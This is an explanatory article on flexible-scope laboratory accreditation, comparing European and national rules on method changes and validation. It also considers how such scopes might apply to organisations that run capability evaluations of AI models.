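# Flexible-scope accreditation and AI evaluation methods that change with each model

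## What is laboratory accreditation, and what is a flexible scope?

Laboratory accreditation is a formal statement by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. A supermarket buying jam, or a regulator deciding whether a radio may go on sale, usually cannot check a test result itself, and accreditation gives it grounds for relying on the laboratory. *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (EA, 2023), published by the European co-operation for Accreditation, an association of national accreditation bodies in and around Europe, uses the definition in ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field. Under that definition, accreditation attests an organisation's competence, impartiality and consistent operation "in performing specific conformity assessment activities". Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process,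 service or person meets stated requirements, and testing is one way of doing it. Accreditation covers only the activities it specifies, so any other result is unaccredited, however good the laboratory is.

Accreditation bodies grant accreditation, and each country usually has one, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or Germany's Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS). A laboratory applies with a description of the tests it wants the accreditation to cover. The accreditation body then sends assessors, who examine the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and the records behind those methods against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. If they are satisfied, the accreditation body issues a certificate and a scope of accreditation, the published statement of what the accreditation covers. Assessors return for surveillance visits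 and, at longer intervals, for a full reassessment.

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and evaluate one another against it. In Europe, evaluators from several accreditation bodies visit a member body, and a council decides whether that member may sign the mutual recognition agreement or remain a signatory. EA (2026) reported that, by June 2026, 44 of its 47 members had signed and it had completed 12 of the 21 peer evaluations scheduled for the year. EA itself was due for re-evaluation in the second half of 2026 by the worldwide association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI).

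This checking makes results acceptable abroad. Accreditation bodies that have signed a recognition arrangement treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a manufacturer should not have to repeat in Poland a test that an accredited laboratory has already done in Portugal. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certification. Global ACI took over the work of both on 1 January 2026 and replaced their two arrangements with one. Accreditations granted under the old arrangements keep their recognition, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026).

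Certification differs from accreditation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A certification body attests that a product, a person or a company's management system meets a standard. An accreditation body attests that a certification body or laboratory can do its job. For example, a jam factory may hold a certificate for its quality management, while the laboratory that measures cadmium in the jam holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Certification bodies need accreditation under other standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 if they certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 if they certify products. Accrediting an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models, would attest that it runs its tests competently, not that any particular model is safe.

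### Fixed and flexible scopes

ISO/IEC 17011 defines a scope of accreditation as the specific activities for which a body seeks or holds accreditation. The details included in a scope vary by field. For a testing laboratory, ILAC's *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010) lists the field of testing, the type of test, the object or material tested, the property measured and a reference to the method. The method may be a standard one, published by a standards organisation or similarly established body, or an in-house one, which the laboratory developed itself or adapted from a standard method.

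A conventional, or fixed, scope names every accredited method or activity, and the laboratory needs a further assessment before it can offer anything new under accreditation. Scope documents can be very long. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-PL-17186-01-01* (2025), the annex to the accreditation certificate of a laboratory that tests electrical and telecommunications equipment, runs to 231 pages.

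Under ISO/IEC 17011, a flexible scope lets laboratories and similar bodies "make changes in methodology and other parameters" that stay within "the competence of the conformity assessment body as confirmed by the accreditation body". The accreditation body assesses in advance how the laboratory develops and checks methods. The laboratory may then alter a method, or add a similar one, and issue accredited results with it before any assessor has looked at the change. It keeps its own list of accredited activities so that customers and assessors can see what the scope's general description currently covers. The best-known limit is that a flexible scope does not extend to a new measurement principle, meaning a different physical or other phenomenon on which the measurement rests.

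A scope can also mix the two kinds. The German annex allows limited flexibility. In the areas it marks, the laboratory may use other editions of the listed standard methods without first telling DAkkS or asking its consent, but everything else stays as listed.

EA gives three reasons why laboratories find fixed scopes restrictive. First, a list of tests describes competence poorly, because people who can do the listed tests well can generally apply the same knowledge to similar tests, and EA does not want the format of the list to determine what a laboratory is accredited for. Second, a laboratory can apply to extend its scope at any time, but the assessment may take longer than a customer's deadline for a tender or contract allows. Third, people who use test results often cannot understand a long technical scope, and EA suggests that a more general description might serve them better.

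The following example of a contract lost to this delay is invented, because EA gives none, but its chemistry comes from ILAC's guideline. A laboratory is accredited to measure cadmium in fruit, jam and other fruit products by atomic absorption spectroscopy, a technique that vaporises the sample and measures how much light of a particular wavelength the metal atoms absorb. A grain importer asks for accredited cadmium results on wheat, with the first shipment due in four weeks. The instrument and the principle are the same as for fruit. Under a fixed scope, the laboratory still has to apply for an extension and wait for an assessment. This may well take more than four weeks, so the importer goes to a competitor that already has cereals on its list. Under a scope that is flexible about food materials, the laboratory does the necessary checking itself, adds cereals to its list and takes the contract.

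"The necessary checking" covers two tasks. Method validation means showing with evidence that a method is fit for its intended use. In the example, this means showing that a procedure designed for jam gives correct cadmium readings on wheat. Method verification means showing that this particular laboratory can correctly perform an already validated method. ILAC's rule in 2010 was that a new or modified method needs both, while an unchanged standard method needs only verification. This exemption from validation ends when a laboratory combines a standard method with something else and uses it for a new purpose. Under a fixed scope, the accreditation body can review the evidence from validation and verification before the laboratory issues its first accredited result, whereas under a flexible scope it reviews a sample afterwards. That is the main drawback of a flexible scope, and EA acknowledges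 that more of the responsibility falls on the laboratory.

ILAC mentioned that flexible scopes give accreditation bodies less administrative work, fewer unplanned visits to extend a scope, and more time for the technical side of an assessment. EA does not require its members to offer flexible scopes, but they must all treat results from laboratories with flexible scopes as equally reliable as results from those with fixed scopes. EA also forbids accreditation bodies and laboratories to present flexibility as a sign of superior competence. The German annex suggests that a little flexibility does not resolve the complaint about unreadable scopes. It gives permission on its second page to use other editions, but still runs for another 229 pages.

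### How the guidance developed

The complaint about delay is more than twenty years old. Steffen (2002), in *The flexible scope of accreditation*, observed that a scope can slow a testing laboratory's response to its customers if it is too rigid about modified methods, or about new methods that use the same measurement principle. Steffen described, with several examples, the flexibility that an early EA document, EA-2/05, allowed. ILAC's General Assembly approved the first edition of its worldwide guideline on scopes, G18, in 2001, and that edition is dated 2002.

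A revised G18 followed in April 2010. ILAC wrote at the time that the idea had been accepted all over the world, but conceded that accreditation bodies still interpreted the term differently and that a number of them offered flexible scopes only in certain fields. The next edition came in December 2021. ILAC's *Revised G18 Document Published* called it a major revision, made necessary by the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011. ILAC also extended the document to cover organisations that run proficiency tests (exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results) and organisations that produce reference materials. The latest ILAC edition dates from January 2024.

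G18 is guidance, but EA's own document, EA-2/15, sets binding requirements for every EA member that chooses to offer flexible scopes. EA issued editions in 2019 and 2023 and gave members until December 2024 to implement the 2023 edition. National policies form the level below, such as *UKAS policy and general guidance for the implementation and management of flexible scopes of accreditation* (UKAS, 2019). In June 2026 EA did not list EA-2/15 as under revision, although it was preparing separate guidance on flexible scopes for proficiency testing providers.

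The merger has so far changed little in these texts. Global ACI is reissuing the ILAC and IAF documents under its own name and numbering, and the old ones remain valid until it adopts equivalents, according to the June publications update from UKAS (2026). The reissued versions listed there were technically the same as the documents they replaced. The August update from UKAS (2026) listed a further batch, including the guideline on scopes for inspection bodies, the counterpart of G18. Neither update lists a reissue of G18 itself, so the January 2024 edition, under ILAC's name and number, still appears to be current. Renumbering alone would not change what it allows.

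### What an AI evaluation consists of

None of this guidance was written with AI models in mind, and an AI evaluation does not look much like a cadmium measurement, but its parts are easy to describe. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help somebody break into computer systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes a common test format called a "capture the flag" challenge. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. A language model alone can only produce text, so the evaluator places it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, prompts it in a set way and helps it recover from errors. The evaluator then tries different instructions, settings and tools to draw out the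 model's best performance, a process called elicitation. It does this on separate practice tasks, because tuning on the test itself would inflate the score. The model then attempts the real task several times, say ten, since it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Software checks each run for the flag, and if the model finds it in six runs, the score is 60 per cent. The evaluator compares this score with a baseline, such as the success rate of human experts or of an earlier model on the same task. If the earlier model succeeded in one run out of ten, the evaluator may conclude that the new one is much better at this kind of intrusion, at least with this scaffold and this amount of effort. A low score would support a weaker conclusion, because a better scaffold might have raised it. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be eliciting anything close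 to a model's ceiling.

An evaluation suite consists of the tasks, software, instructions and scoring rules. In accreditation terms, the evaluator would be the laboratory and the model would be the object under test. A suite that the evaluator built itself would be an in-house method, which requires validation, not just verification.

Writing before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the institute judged the science of model evaluation "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a system is safe. That judgement concerns the certification of models and leaves open whether an accreditation body could vouch for the competence of the people who test them. But the institute also called model evaluation a rapidly evolving science and said that it routinely revised its approach, which makes it hard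 to draw up a fixed list of accredited methods. Evaluators rewrite their suites as models improve, and under a fixed scope every rewritten suite would need a new assessment before its results could count as accredited. A flexible scope might remove that wait if an accreditation body could confirm an evaluator's competence once, within set boundaries, and let the evaluator revise its suite for each new model. Later assessors would still need to be able to establish that the evaluator had validated the versions they never saw in advance.

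## What may a laboratory change without asking first?

An accreditation body sets the boundaries of a flexible scope through the wording of its entries. A fixed scope might list cadmium in jam by atomic absorption, with the procedure's number and revision. A flexible scope might list metals in food by atomic absorption and leave the details to the laboratory's own list. According to ILAC's *Guidelines for describing Scope of Accreditation* (2024), the latest edition of G18, this kind of grouping is the main feature of a flexible scope, and items belong in one group if testing them takes the same competence. The laboratory may work anywhere inside the group but has to apply for an extension to go outside it, as it would under a fixed scope.

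How much a laboratory may change therefore depends heavily on how general an entry may be. In Italy the laboratory proposes the wording when it applies, and the national accreditation body, Accredia, may require narrower wording. Under Accredia's *Requirements for Accreditation with Flexible Scope* (2022), a laboratory may ask for "metals" or "PCBs" (a family of industrial pollutants) as the substances it measures, but not for "chemical parameters" or "contaminants", which Accredia considers too broad. If it asks for "food" as the material, it can later add different foods to its list, but if it asks for "honey", it can add only other kinds of honey.

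### Four degrees of freedom

For testing laboratories, ILAC lists four things that an accreditation body may leave open, which it calls degrees of freedom.

A laboratory may change the material or product it tests. In one of ILAC's examples, a laboratory that measures cadmium in fruit products may start to measure it in vegetable products. ILAC's other example is electromagnetic compatibility testing, which shows whether a device disturbs other electronics or is disturbed by them. A laboratory may run these tests on many kinds of electrical equipment.

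A flexible scope may also let the laboratory change the characteristic it measures. In ILAC's example, a laboratory that measures cadmium in food goes on to measure other trace elements in food, using the same measurement principle.

For a given material and characteristic, the laboratory may change the method's performance, meaning its measuring range or its measurement uncertainty. Measurement uncertainty is the margin around a result within which the true value probably lies. For example, the laboratory might start reporting cadmium at lower concentrations than before.

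ILAC is more cautious about the last degree of freedom, the method itself. The laboratory may introduce methods equivalent to those its accreditation already covers. ILAC's example is ultrasonic testing of welds, in which an inspector sends sound pulses through the metal to find hidden flaws. Several standards organisations publish similar methods for this, and the laboratory may switch between them.

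An accreditation body can grant these freedoms separately, so a laboratory may be free to add materials while its methods stay fixed. ILAC also lets the degree of flexibility differ between technical fields, and advises accreditation bodies to consider the risk in each activity. Its four degrees are only examples, and national bodies have categorized flexibility differently.

ILAC's text is unclear about how new a method may be. In its one example, on welds, somebody else wrote both methods and the laboratory only has to verify the second. But where ILAC rules out new measurement principles, it lists developing new in-house methods among the things a flexible scope can otherwise permit, so it evidently expects some laboratories to write their own. An in-house method that resembles an accredited one clearly fits the text. Whether a method that shares only its measurement principle with the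 accredited ones also fits is less clear and depends on the accreditation body.

### The limit on measurement principles

OLAS's *Management of fixed and flexible accreditation scopes* (2019), the policy of Luxembourg's accreditation body, defines a measurement principle as the "physical, chemical or biological phenomenon" on which a test rests, adapting a definition from the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement). It defines a method as a general description of how the operations in a test fit together, so many methods can rest on one principle. For example, a laboratory using atomic absorption can change the acid that dissolves its samples, the dilution or the make of instrument without changing how the atoms absorb light. OLAS's wording comes from laboratory science, and it is unclear what would count as the measurement principle in a test of software such as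 an AI evaluation.

Accredia gives an example of a change that a laboratory may not make without asking first. A laboratory has flexible accreditation for measuring metals in water with methods based on atomic absorption, and it wants to add a method based on inductively coupled plasma (ICP). ICP feeds the sample into a very hot ionised gas and detects either the light that the atoms give off or the ions themselves. The laboratory must apply for an extension because its scope does not include this technique, even though it would be measuring the same metals in the same water and many chemists would consider the new instrument an improvement.

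A laboratory may still face a check when it changes equipment but keeps the same measurement principle. If a laboratory in Luxembourg replaces an automated analyser with another that uses the same principle, it must send OLAS a comparison of the two machines' results. A technical auditor reviews the comparison on paper, and the laboratory may publish accredited results from the new machine only after the auditor accepts it. If the new analyser uses a different principle, OLAS arranges an on-site audit. OLAS's summary table marks same-principle replacement as "allowed" under both fixed and flexible scopes, which makes the process sound less restricted than it is.

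### The limit on new competence

The other limit in ILAC's guideline is that a change must not involve a competence the accreditation body has not assessed. ILAC does not define what counts as a new competence and expects each accreditation body to decide.

The limit on new skills rules out more changes than the limit on new measurement principles. A new principle will nearly always need skills that the assessors have not seen, but a laboratory can also need new skills while the principle stays the same. When a standards organisation revises a method, Accredia normally lets a laboratory adopt the revision under its flexible scope if the testing technique has not changed. If the revision makes major changes or calls for new competences, Accredia may tell the laboratory that it cannot do this. Accredia also refuses flexibility for methods that depend on the operator's own skill in each determination,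 such as growing microbes in culture. In microbiology it accepts flexibility only for automated instruments.

Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, reaches a similar result by defining "technique" broadly. Its *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024) includes sample preparation, extraction, analysis and detection in the term, and requires an application for a significant change in any of them. Suppose a laboratory measures cadmium by atomic absorption and wants to dissolve its samples in a very different way, without changing the measurement principle. Under OLAS's rules the laboratory could make the change itself, provided that its scope leaves methods open, but under INAB's rules it would probably have to apply, because sample preparation is part of the technique.

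Accreditation bodies can also disagree about the same kind of change. INAB does not let a testing laboratory use a flexible scope to move from a manual to an automated system, even if the underlying technique stays the same. Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation (PJLA), a private American accreditation body, allows a comparable change in calibration. In *Accredited and Adaptive*, a webinar for PJLA's customers, Anastasopoulos explained that a flexible scope allows a calibration laboratory, for example, to replace a manual process with an automated one, as long as it documents that the two are equivalent.

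### Why calibration laboratories get less room

ILAC gives calibration laboratories, which compare instruments with references of known value, much less freedom than testing laboratories. A calibration scope states the laboratory's calibration and measurement capability (CMC), which is the smallest uncertainty it can provide. ILAC treats any change to the method, measuring range or uncertainty that could affect the CMC as outside the laboratory's existing competence, so a flexible scope cannot allow it.

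This means calibration laboratories have no flexibility over method performance. For example, a calibration scope issued by Swedac (2024), the Swedish accreditation body, covers the timing of tapping machines, which hammer on floors in sound insulation tests. The range is 50 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the smallest uncertainty the laboratory can claim (its CMC) is 1 millisecond. If the laboratory halved its uncertainty, it would need an assessment before it could claim the better figure under accreditation, whereas a testing laboratory with flexibility over performance could validate a similar improvement itself. ILAC presumably requires this because a calibration laboratory's customers use the published uncertainty in their own calculations, so an unchecked error would spread into other laboratories' results.

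A calibration laboratory may change fairly little without asking first. It may revise its in-house procedures as long as its calibration and measurement capability (CMC) is unaffected, and a general entry such as "direct current source" can cover many types of instrument without a flexible scope. INAB leaves calibration out of its policy. The Finnish accreditation body, FINAS, allows calibration laboratories to adopt new versions of a method that leave the CMC unchanged, and considers a fixed scope sufficient for everything else (*Rules for Accredited Scopes*, 2024).

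### European rules and the British policy

Under EA's binding requirements, the accreditation body decides how to define the scope and whether a particular laboratory gets any flexibility. EA encourages its members to offer flexible scopes, but a laboratory has no right to one. The laboratory may not use its flexibility to move outside the scope's boundaries, or into a field that a different accreditation standard covers, without the usual assessment. For example, a testing laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 could not use a flexible scope to start certifying products under ISO/IEC 17065.

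EA lets accreditation bodies grant a flexible scope only to laboratories that have shown they have a process for designing and developing their activities, including the validation described in the next section. It also tells accreditation bodies to consider how familiar they are with the activity, and warns that for new and emerging activities "the competency requirements may not yet be fully known". This makes the competence limit harder to apply, because an accreditation body cannot easily judge whether a change needs a new competence before it knows which competences the work requires.

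The British policy, GEN 4, gives the most detailed account of where new methods fit. The rules described here are from its first edition (UKAS, 2019). A laboratory preparing an application should work from the second edition, which UKAS published in November 2024 and still listed as current in July 2026 (UKAS, 2026).

UKAS considers a flexible scope inappropriate for introducing a new activity unless the laboratory has already shown competence in "the key components involved". For testing and calibration laboratories, its example of a new activity is a new analytical technique. UKAS also bars new principles that fall outside the agreed bounds of the scope. These rules are less restrictive than they sound, because UKAS tests the parts of the work and does not ask whether the laboratory has combined them in this way before.

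GEN 4 applies that approach most generously to research and development laboratories, which sometimes receive non-routine samples that need their own method, "one that may never be used again". UKAS allows such a laboratory to develop the method under its existing accreditation if it has already shown UKAS that it is competent in each key component, from preparing the sample to testing it, and that it can design and validate a method that is fit for purpose. It can show this by documenting a general process that it will follow each time. It also needs experienced staff who understand the technology and can review the validation data before they authorise the method.

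Under the rule, a method never needs a fixed entry. UKAS assesses how the laboratory develops methods, and the laboratory may introduce and retire a method before an assessor next visits. Of the provisions in these policies, this one comes closest to what a laboratory with constantly changing methods would need. However, it assumes that only the combination of parts is new and that UKAS has already seen every part.

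UKAS's other examples involve smaller changes. A laboratory that analyses soil for a range of pesticides may add a pesticide that its original validation did not cover. A laboratory that tests how pipes withstand temperature and pressure may also test the fittings that connect them. If a customer asks for a different standard method that is technically equivalent to an accredited one, the laboratory may review the differences and authorise the method itself. UKAS's example is two standards that require the same equipment and competence and differ only in some timings. The laboratory may do the same when a standards organisation revises a method, which happens often in electromagnetic compatibility testing.

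UKAS and EA differ on new locations. The 2019 edition of GEN 4 allowed a flexible scope to cover them, including temporary laboratories on building sites, if the laboratory told UKAS in advance. Under the 2023 edition of EA's requirements, a laboratory may not list an activity at a new location until the accreditation body has added that location to the accreditation. UKAS now has a new edition of GEN 4 and a separate policy statement on temporary facilities, both dated November 2024.

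### Would a national body accept a wholly new in-house method?

The national policies all require an assessment for a new technique or principle, but they differ on methods that a laboratory writes from scratch using a technique it already has. The table compares their rules for testing laboratories. PJLA's rules come from its *Scopes of Accreditation Policy* (2025), which gives each entry on a scope a code, with F0 for a fixed entry and F1 to F5 for different kinds of flexibility.

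| Accreditation body | What a testing laboratory may change | Wholly new in-house method without prior assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| UKAS, United Kingdom (2019 edition) | Materials, characteristics, equivalent or revised standard methods, methods developed for particular samples | Yes, if UKAS has assessed every key component and the laboratory's process for developing methods |
| OLAS, Luxembourg | Objects tested, characteristics, methods, method performance | Yes, if the scope leaves methods open and the principle is already on it |
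| Accredia, Italy | Materials, characteristics, revisions of methods, additional methods | Yes, on a testing technique already in the scope |
| PJLA, United States | F1: items or materials. F2: revisions of standard methods. F3: characteristics. F4: revisions of the laboratory's own methods. F5: equivalent methods | Only under F5, and only if it is equivalent to an accredited method for the same characteristic |
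| INAB, Ireland | Measuring range; new characteristics or tests; new materials; equipment or kits where the underlying methodology stays the same | No category for it, though a new test on an accredited technique may qualify |
| FINAS, Finland | Materials, characteristics, and alternative methods or versions that use the same technique | No |
| Swedac, Sweden | Depends on the type of flexibility that the scope states | Not under type 1, which allows new versions of standard methods and editorial changes to others |

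Of the three accreditation bodies that let a laboratory add methods it has developed itself, Accredia says so most plainly. It allows them on the same terms as standard methods, if they use the same testing technique. OLAS lists "designing a new method" among the changes that a laboratory with freedom over methods may make. It asks these laboratories to have staff who can demonstrate their competence to modify, develop and validate methods.

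FINAS, by contrast, does not let Finnish laboratories introduce entirely new procedures under a flexible scope, and it gives methods as an example of a procedure. Laboratories have to apply for an extension to add them. FINAS considers a flexible scope suitable where several alternative methods already exist for the same technique, or where one method can detect many substances. It mentions laboratories that screen for drugs and need to identify new ones. Such a laboratory can keep up with new drugs on the market with very little change to its method.

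PJLA's F5 lies somewhere between these positions. In PJLA's example, a laboratory is accredited to determine the ash content of flour by burning a sample in a furnace and weighing what is left. Under F5, it may use the same technique on other foods, by other validated methods, including its own. F5 is the only code a laboratory can request, and PJLA assigns the others according to how the entry is worded. So a laboratory that wants to add its own new methods has to request F5, and each new method has to be equivalent to an accredited one.

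INAB's four categories are more open to interpretation. They do not mention new methods, but they allow new tests, and INAB requires validation or verification of anything a laboratory adds. A laboratory might reasonably read this as permission to write a new procedure for a new test on an accredited technique. INAB rules out that reading in one area, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. It allows flexibility for commercial PCR kits used within the manufacturer's instructions, but bars laboratories' own PCR methods from flexible scopes.

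In Sweden, what a laboratory may change without asking first depends on its scope. Swedac (2026) describes its policy, now in its thirteenth issue, dated 3 March 2026, as its application of EA-2/15. Swedac's *Accreditation with flexible scope* explains that there are different degrees of flexibility. In the 2024 calibration scope with the tapping machines, each entry shows whether it is flexible and, if so, gives a type number, and a key explains the numbers. A customer has to read the key to know whether the laboratory may only adopt a new edition of a standard or may do more.

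Accreditation bodies also differ on fields where methods change quickly. Next-generation sequencing reads very large numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and medical laboratories use it to look for genetic disorders. INAB excludes it from flexible scopes "at present". UKAS (2025) encourages flexible scopes for laboratories that offer many genomic tests because these laboratories change so fast. According to UKAS's *Guidance for ISO 15189 2022 accredited medical laboratories* (2026), however, the vast majority of accredited medical laboratories still have fixed scopes, although a growing number have chosen to make part of theirs flexible.

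If laboratories in Milan and Helsinki each write a new method for cadmium using an atomic absorption technique they already have accredited, the Milan laboratory may validate its method, add it to its list and issue accredited results. The Helsinki laboratory has to apply for accreditation of its method and wait. Once both methods are accredited, EA's rule of equal recognition applies to both, even though an assessor has examined the Helsinki method and may not yet have seen the Milan one.

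For a laboratory that mostly revises methods it already has, the rules on revision matter more than those on new methods, and they also differ between accreditation bodies. Under PJLA's F4, a scope that cites the laboratory's procedure as "CAB-SOP-1234, Rev. 4" covers only the fourth revision, while one that cites "CAB-SOP-1234" lets the laboratory introduce new revisions using the same technique. How much a revision may change is less clear. PJLA's policy includes a bracketed condition that the method "must contain no modifications", which is difficult to reconcile with permission to revise it, while Anastasopoulos describes F4 as covering modified in-house methods that the laboratory has validated. Swedac's type 1 allows only editorial changes to a non-standard method, so a laboratory could correct the wording of its own procedure but not change a step in the test.

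## How is a changed method validated, and who checks it?

In one example from GEN 4, the UKAS policy on flexible scope (2019), an accredited laboratory measures a range of pesticides in soil, and a customer asks for one that the laboratory has never validated its method for. UKAS gives only this outline, so suppose that the customer is a developer who wants to build houses on an old orchard and has to send soil results to the Environment Agency, the regulator in England. The agency's *MCERTS standard for laboratories undertaking chemical testing of soil* requires soil data submitted for regulatory purposes to come from methods accredited both to ISO/IEC 17025 and to the agency's own performance standard, so the developer could not use an unaccredited result, however accurate it was.

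The laboratory's scope lets it add pesticides without waiting for an assessor. It still has to do all the work an assessor would otherwise have examined first, and keep the evidence.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires when a method changes

Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 covers choosing, verifying and validating methods, and it applies in the same way under fixed and flexible scopes. OLAS's *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019) quotes the main passages. In-house and modified methods need validation, as in ILAC's rule, and the validation must be "as extensive as is necessary to meet the needs of the given application", so the amount of work depends on how the customer will use the result. If the regulator's limit for the new pesticide is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of soil and the method cannot detect less than 0.1, the method is unfit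 for testing the orchard, even if it measures higher concentrations very accurately. It might still be adequate for a farmer checking the site of a spill.

A laboratory that changes a validated method must work out what the change affects, and validate the method again if the change undermines the original validation. For example, to detect a new pesticide, a laboratory may have to alter the solvent or the instrument settings. That could make its measurements less accurate for pesticides it has reported correctly for years, so it may have to revalidate the method for those too.

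Under UKAS's guidance on the standard, a laboratory must plan how it develops a method and assign the work to qualified staff whom its management has authorised. It must show that it can operate the method before using it in accredited work, and again if it changes any component.

These clauses are general enough to leave much room for interpretation, and some accreditation bodies have spelled out what they expect. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) sets out which situations require full validation and which require only verification.

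| Situation | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| Standard method, unmodified | Verify that it achieves the published performance |
| Standard method modified, for example for a different material, concentration range or substance | Validate, to an extent that depends on the risk |
| Method the laboratory developed itself | Validate |
| Method from the scientific literature, with or without performance data | Validate |
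| Validated method, but with different equipment, reagents, surroundings or staff | Verify that the change has no significant effect |
| Archived method brought back into use | Verify that it still performs as before |
| One-off or special analysis | Validate as far as circumstances allow |

Adding a pesticide to its method means measuring a different substance, so the soil laboratory has to validate the changed method. It would only have to verify the method if it had replaced an instrument or hired a new analyst.

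The laboratory first judges which kind of change it is making. The Standards Council of Canada accepts verification alone for a modified method if the laboratory can show that its departures from the standard are not significant. The definition of a standard method is also open to argument, and European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, an answer on EA's website, calls it very important. OLAS leaves the decision to its technical auditors and accepts that publication in a scientific journal can make a method standard, but the Canadian table requires validation for a method taken from the literature. A laboratory that copies the orchard method from a journal article could therefore have considerably more work to do in Canada than in Luxembourg.

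Accredia does not allow Italian laboratories with flexible scopes to use that flexibility as a reason to simplify validation. A laboratory using the Canadian entry for one-off analyses might be tempted to validate a method less thoroughly than usual when an order is urgent.

### Accepting the order

EA adds management requirements to these technical rules. A laboratory with a flexible scope has to document how it designs and introduces a new activity. The document has to cover how the laboratory decides what the activity must achieve, develops it, validates in advance that the plan will meet the requirements and verifies afterwards that the work met them. It also has to show who is responsible and how the laboratory stays within its scope. Belgium's accreditation body, BELAC, requires this process to lead to a "go/no go" decision (*Accreditation certificate and corresponding scope of accreditation*,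 2025).

For the orchard, the process starts with contract review, the check a laboratory makes before accepting an order. The laboratory confirms that the new pesticide falls within its flexible scope, that it has the staff and equipment to develop and validate the method, and that the accreditation body knows about every site it will use. UKAS also expects the laboratory to make sure it understands what the customer needs, so it would ask about the regulator's limit of 0.05 milligrams at this stage.

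Because the laboratory has not measured this pesticide before, EA requires it to tell the developer at this stage that it cannot issue an accredited report until it has established and authorised the activity. It must also explain how this affects the price and the delivery date. The developer may learn, for example, that the first results will take four weeks instead of one, and can then decide whether to look for a laboratory that already measures the pesticide.

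### Validating the method

To check whether its method gives the right answer, the laboratory needs samples whose true pesticide content it knows, so it cannot use the developer's orchard soil. The Standards Council of Canada wants laboratories to use certified reference materials, which come with a known value, when these are available. Otherwise, the laboratory can compare its method with an established one or "spike" clean samples by adding a known amount of the pesticide.

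Suppose the laboratory adds 0.50 milligrams per kilogram of the pesticide to sandy soil that contains none, then puts the soil through the whole procedure. The recovery is the amount found divided by the amount added, so if the method finds 0.46 milligrams per kilogram, the recovery is 92 per cent. The Standards Council of Canada asks for clean samples that resemble what customers send in, which may mean testing several kinds of soil. On a peaty soil, which holds the pesticide more tightly, the method might find only 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, a recovery of 58 per cent. If the laboratory has decided to accept recoveries from 70 to 120 per cent, the method passes on the sandy soil but fails on the peaty one.

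Good recovery from a spiked sample can overstate how well a method works, because a pesticide that has been in the ground for thirty years may be harder to extract than one the analyst added that morning. The Standards Council of Canada warns that even reference materials can understate the variation in real samples, and advises laboratories to consider using naturally contaminated samples.

Good recovery alone is not enough to validate the method. For a method that produces a number, OLAS also expects the laboratory to determine:

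- how closely results agree when it repeats the test at once and over a longer period
- the lowest amounts it can detect and quantify
- whether other substances interfere
- how well the method tolerates small variations in the procedure
- the measurement uncertainty

OLAS accepts less validation for a minor modification than for a newly developed method, so the laboratory may be able to rely on its earlier work for some performance characteristics, such as how small changes in temperature affect the method, if it can justify doing so.

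The laboratory has to set the acceptable recovery range of 70 to 120 per cent before it sees the results. Otherwise, a laboratory with a customer waiting could get a recovery of 64 per cent and lower the minimum to 60. Accredia requires the laboratory's procedure to specify how it sets acceptance criteria for each performance characteristic, and the laboratory then uses those criteria to declare the method valid or not. The Standards Council of Canada lets a laboratory use one general validation plan for many projects. This suits a flexible scope because every new pesticide goes through the same steps, and an assessor can see at once if the laboratory skipped one.

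The laboratory keeps the evidence in a file. Under the Standards Council of Canada's rules, the file includes the method, the validation plan, the performance figures and how the laboratory calculated them, the criteria, the estimated uncertainty and the intended use. The raw data should also be available. UKAS also wants the history of the decision, including how the laboratory developed and approved the method, how it assessed the risks and why it made each modification. The records must let an assessor who was not there follow the events that led to the new method. OLAS expects the laboratory to keep adding results from its routine quality controls and from comparisons with other laboratories.

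A person authorised by the laboratory's management then reviews the file and approves the method. UKAS wants to be told as early as possible if the people in these roles change. The approval replaces the assessor's prior review, and the approver works for a company that wants to deliver the order. EA requires the laboratory to define who is responsible, but its flexible-scope requirements do not say that the approver must be someone other than the person who developed the method.

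### The List and the first accredited report

Once the method is approved, the laboratory may add the pesticide to its list of accredited activities, which EA calls the List. EA allows this update only after the laboratory has done the technical work properly and authorised the activity. The laboratory can then issue its first accredited report to the developer. Under UKAS's policy, the report must state that the result falls within the flexible scope.

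The accreditation body's published scope must refer to the List. EA requires the List to contain at least the details that ISO/IEC 17011 requires in a scope. The laboratory must make the List public on request unless it has a good reason not to, such as a regulatory requirement. In Italy the laboratory fills in the List on Accredia's website, where anyone can search it. Accredia asks testing laboratories to give the material, property measured, technique and method, with a revision number for in-house methods.

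BTTG's *Flexible Scope Accreditation List* (2026), from a British testing company, shows how simple a List can be. The one-page document, in its tenth version in February 2026, gives the type of test, the standards BTTG follows and the date each test became accredited under the flexible scope. Customers can use these dates to check that a report came after the accreditation. BELAC requires the List to show beyond doubt when each activity began to count as accredited, and the laboratory must be able to trace the basis for that decision.

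If a method exists in several versions, a List needs to give more than the method's name. UKAS's policy on genomic tests requires laboratories that read DNA with gene panels, which are sets of genes tested together, to give at least the panel's name, its version number and the disorder it tests for. A result from version 3 of a panel then corresponds to a different entry from a result from version 2, and assessors can ask to see the validation for that version.

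### When the validation fails

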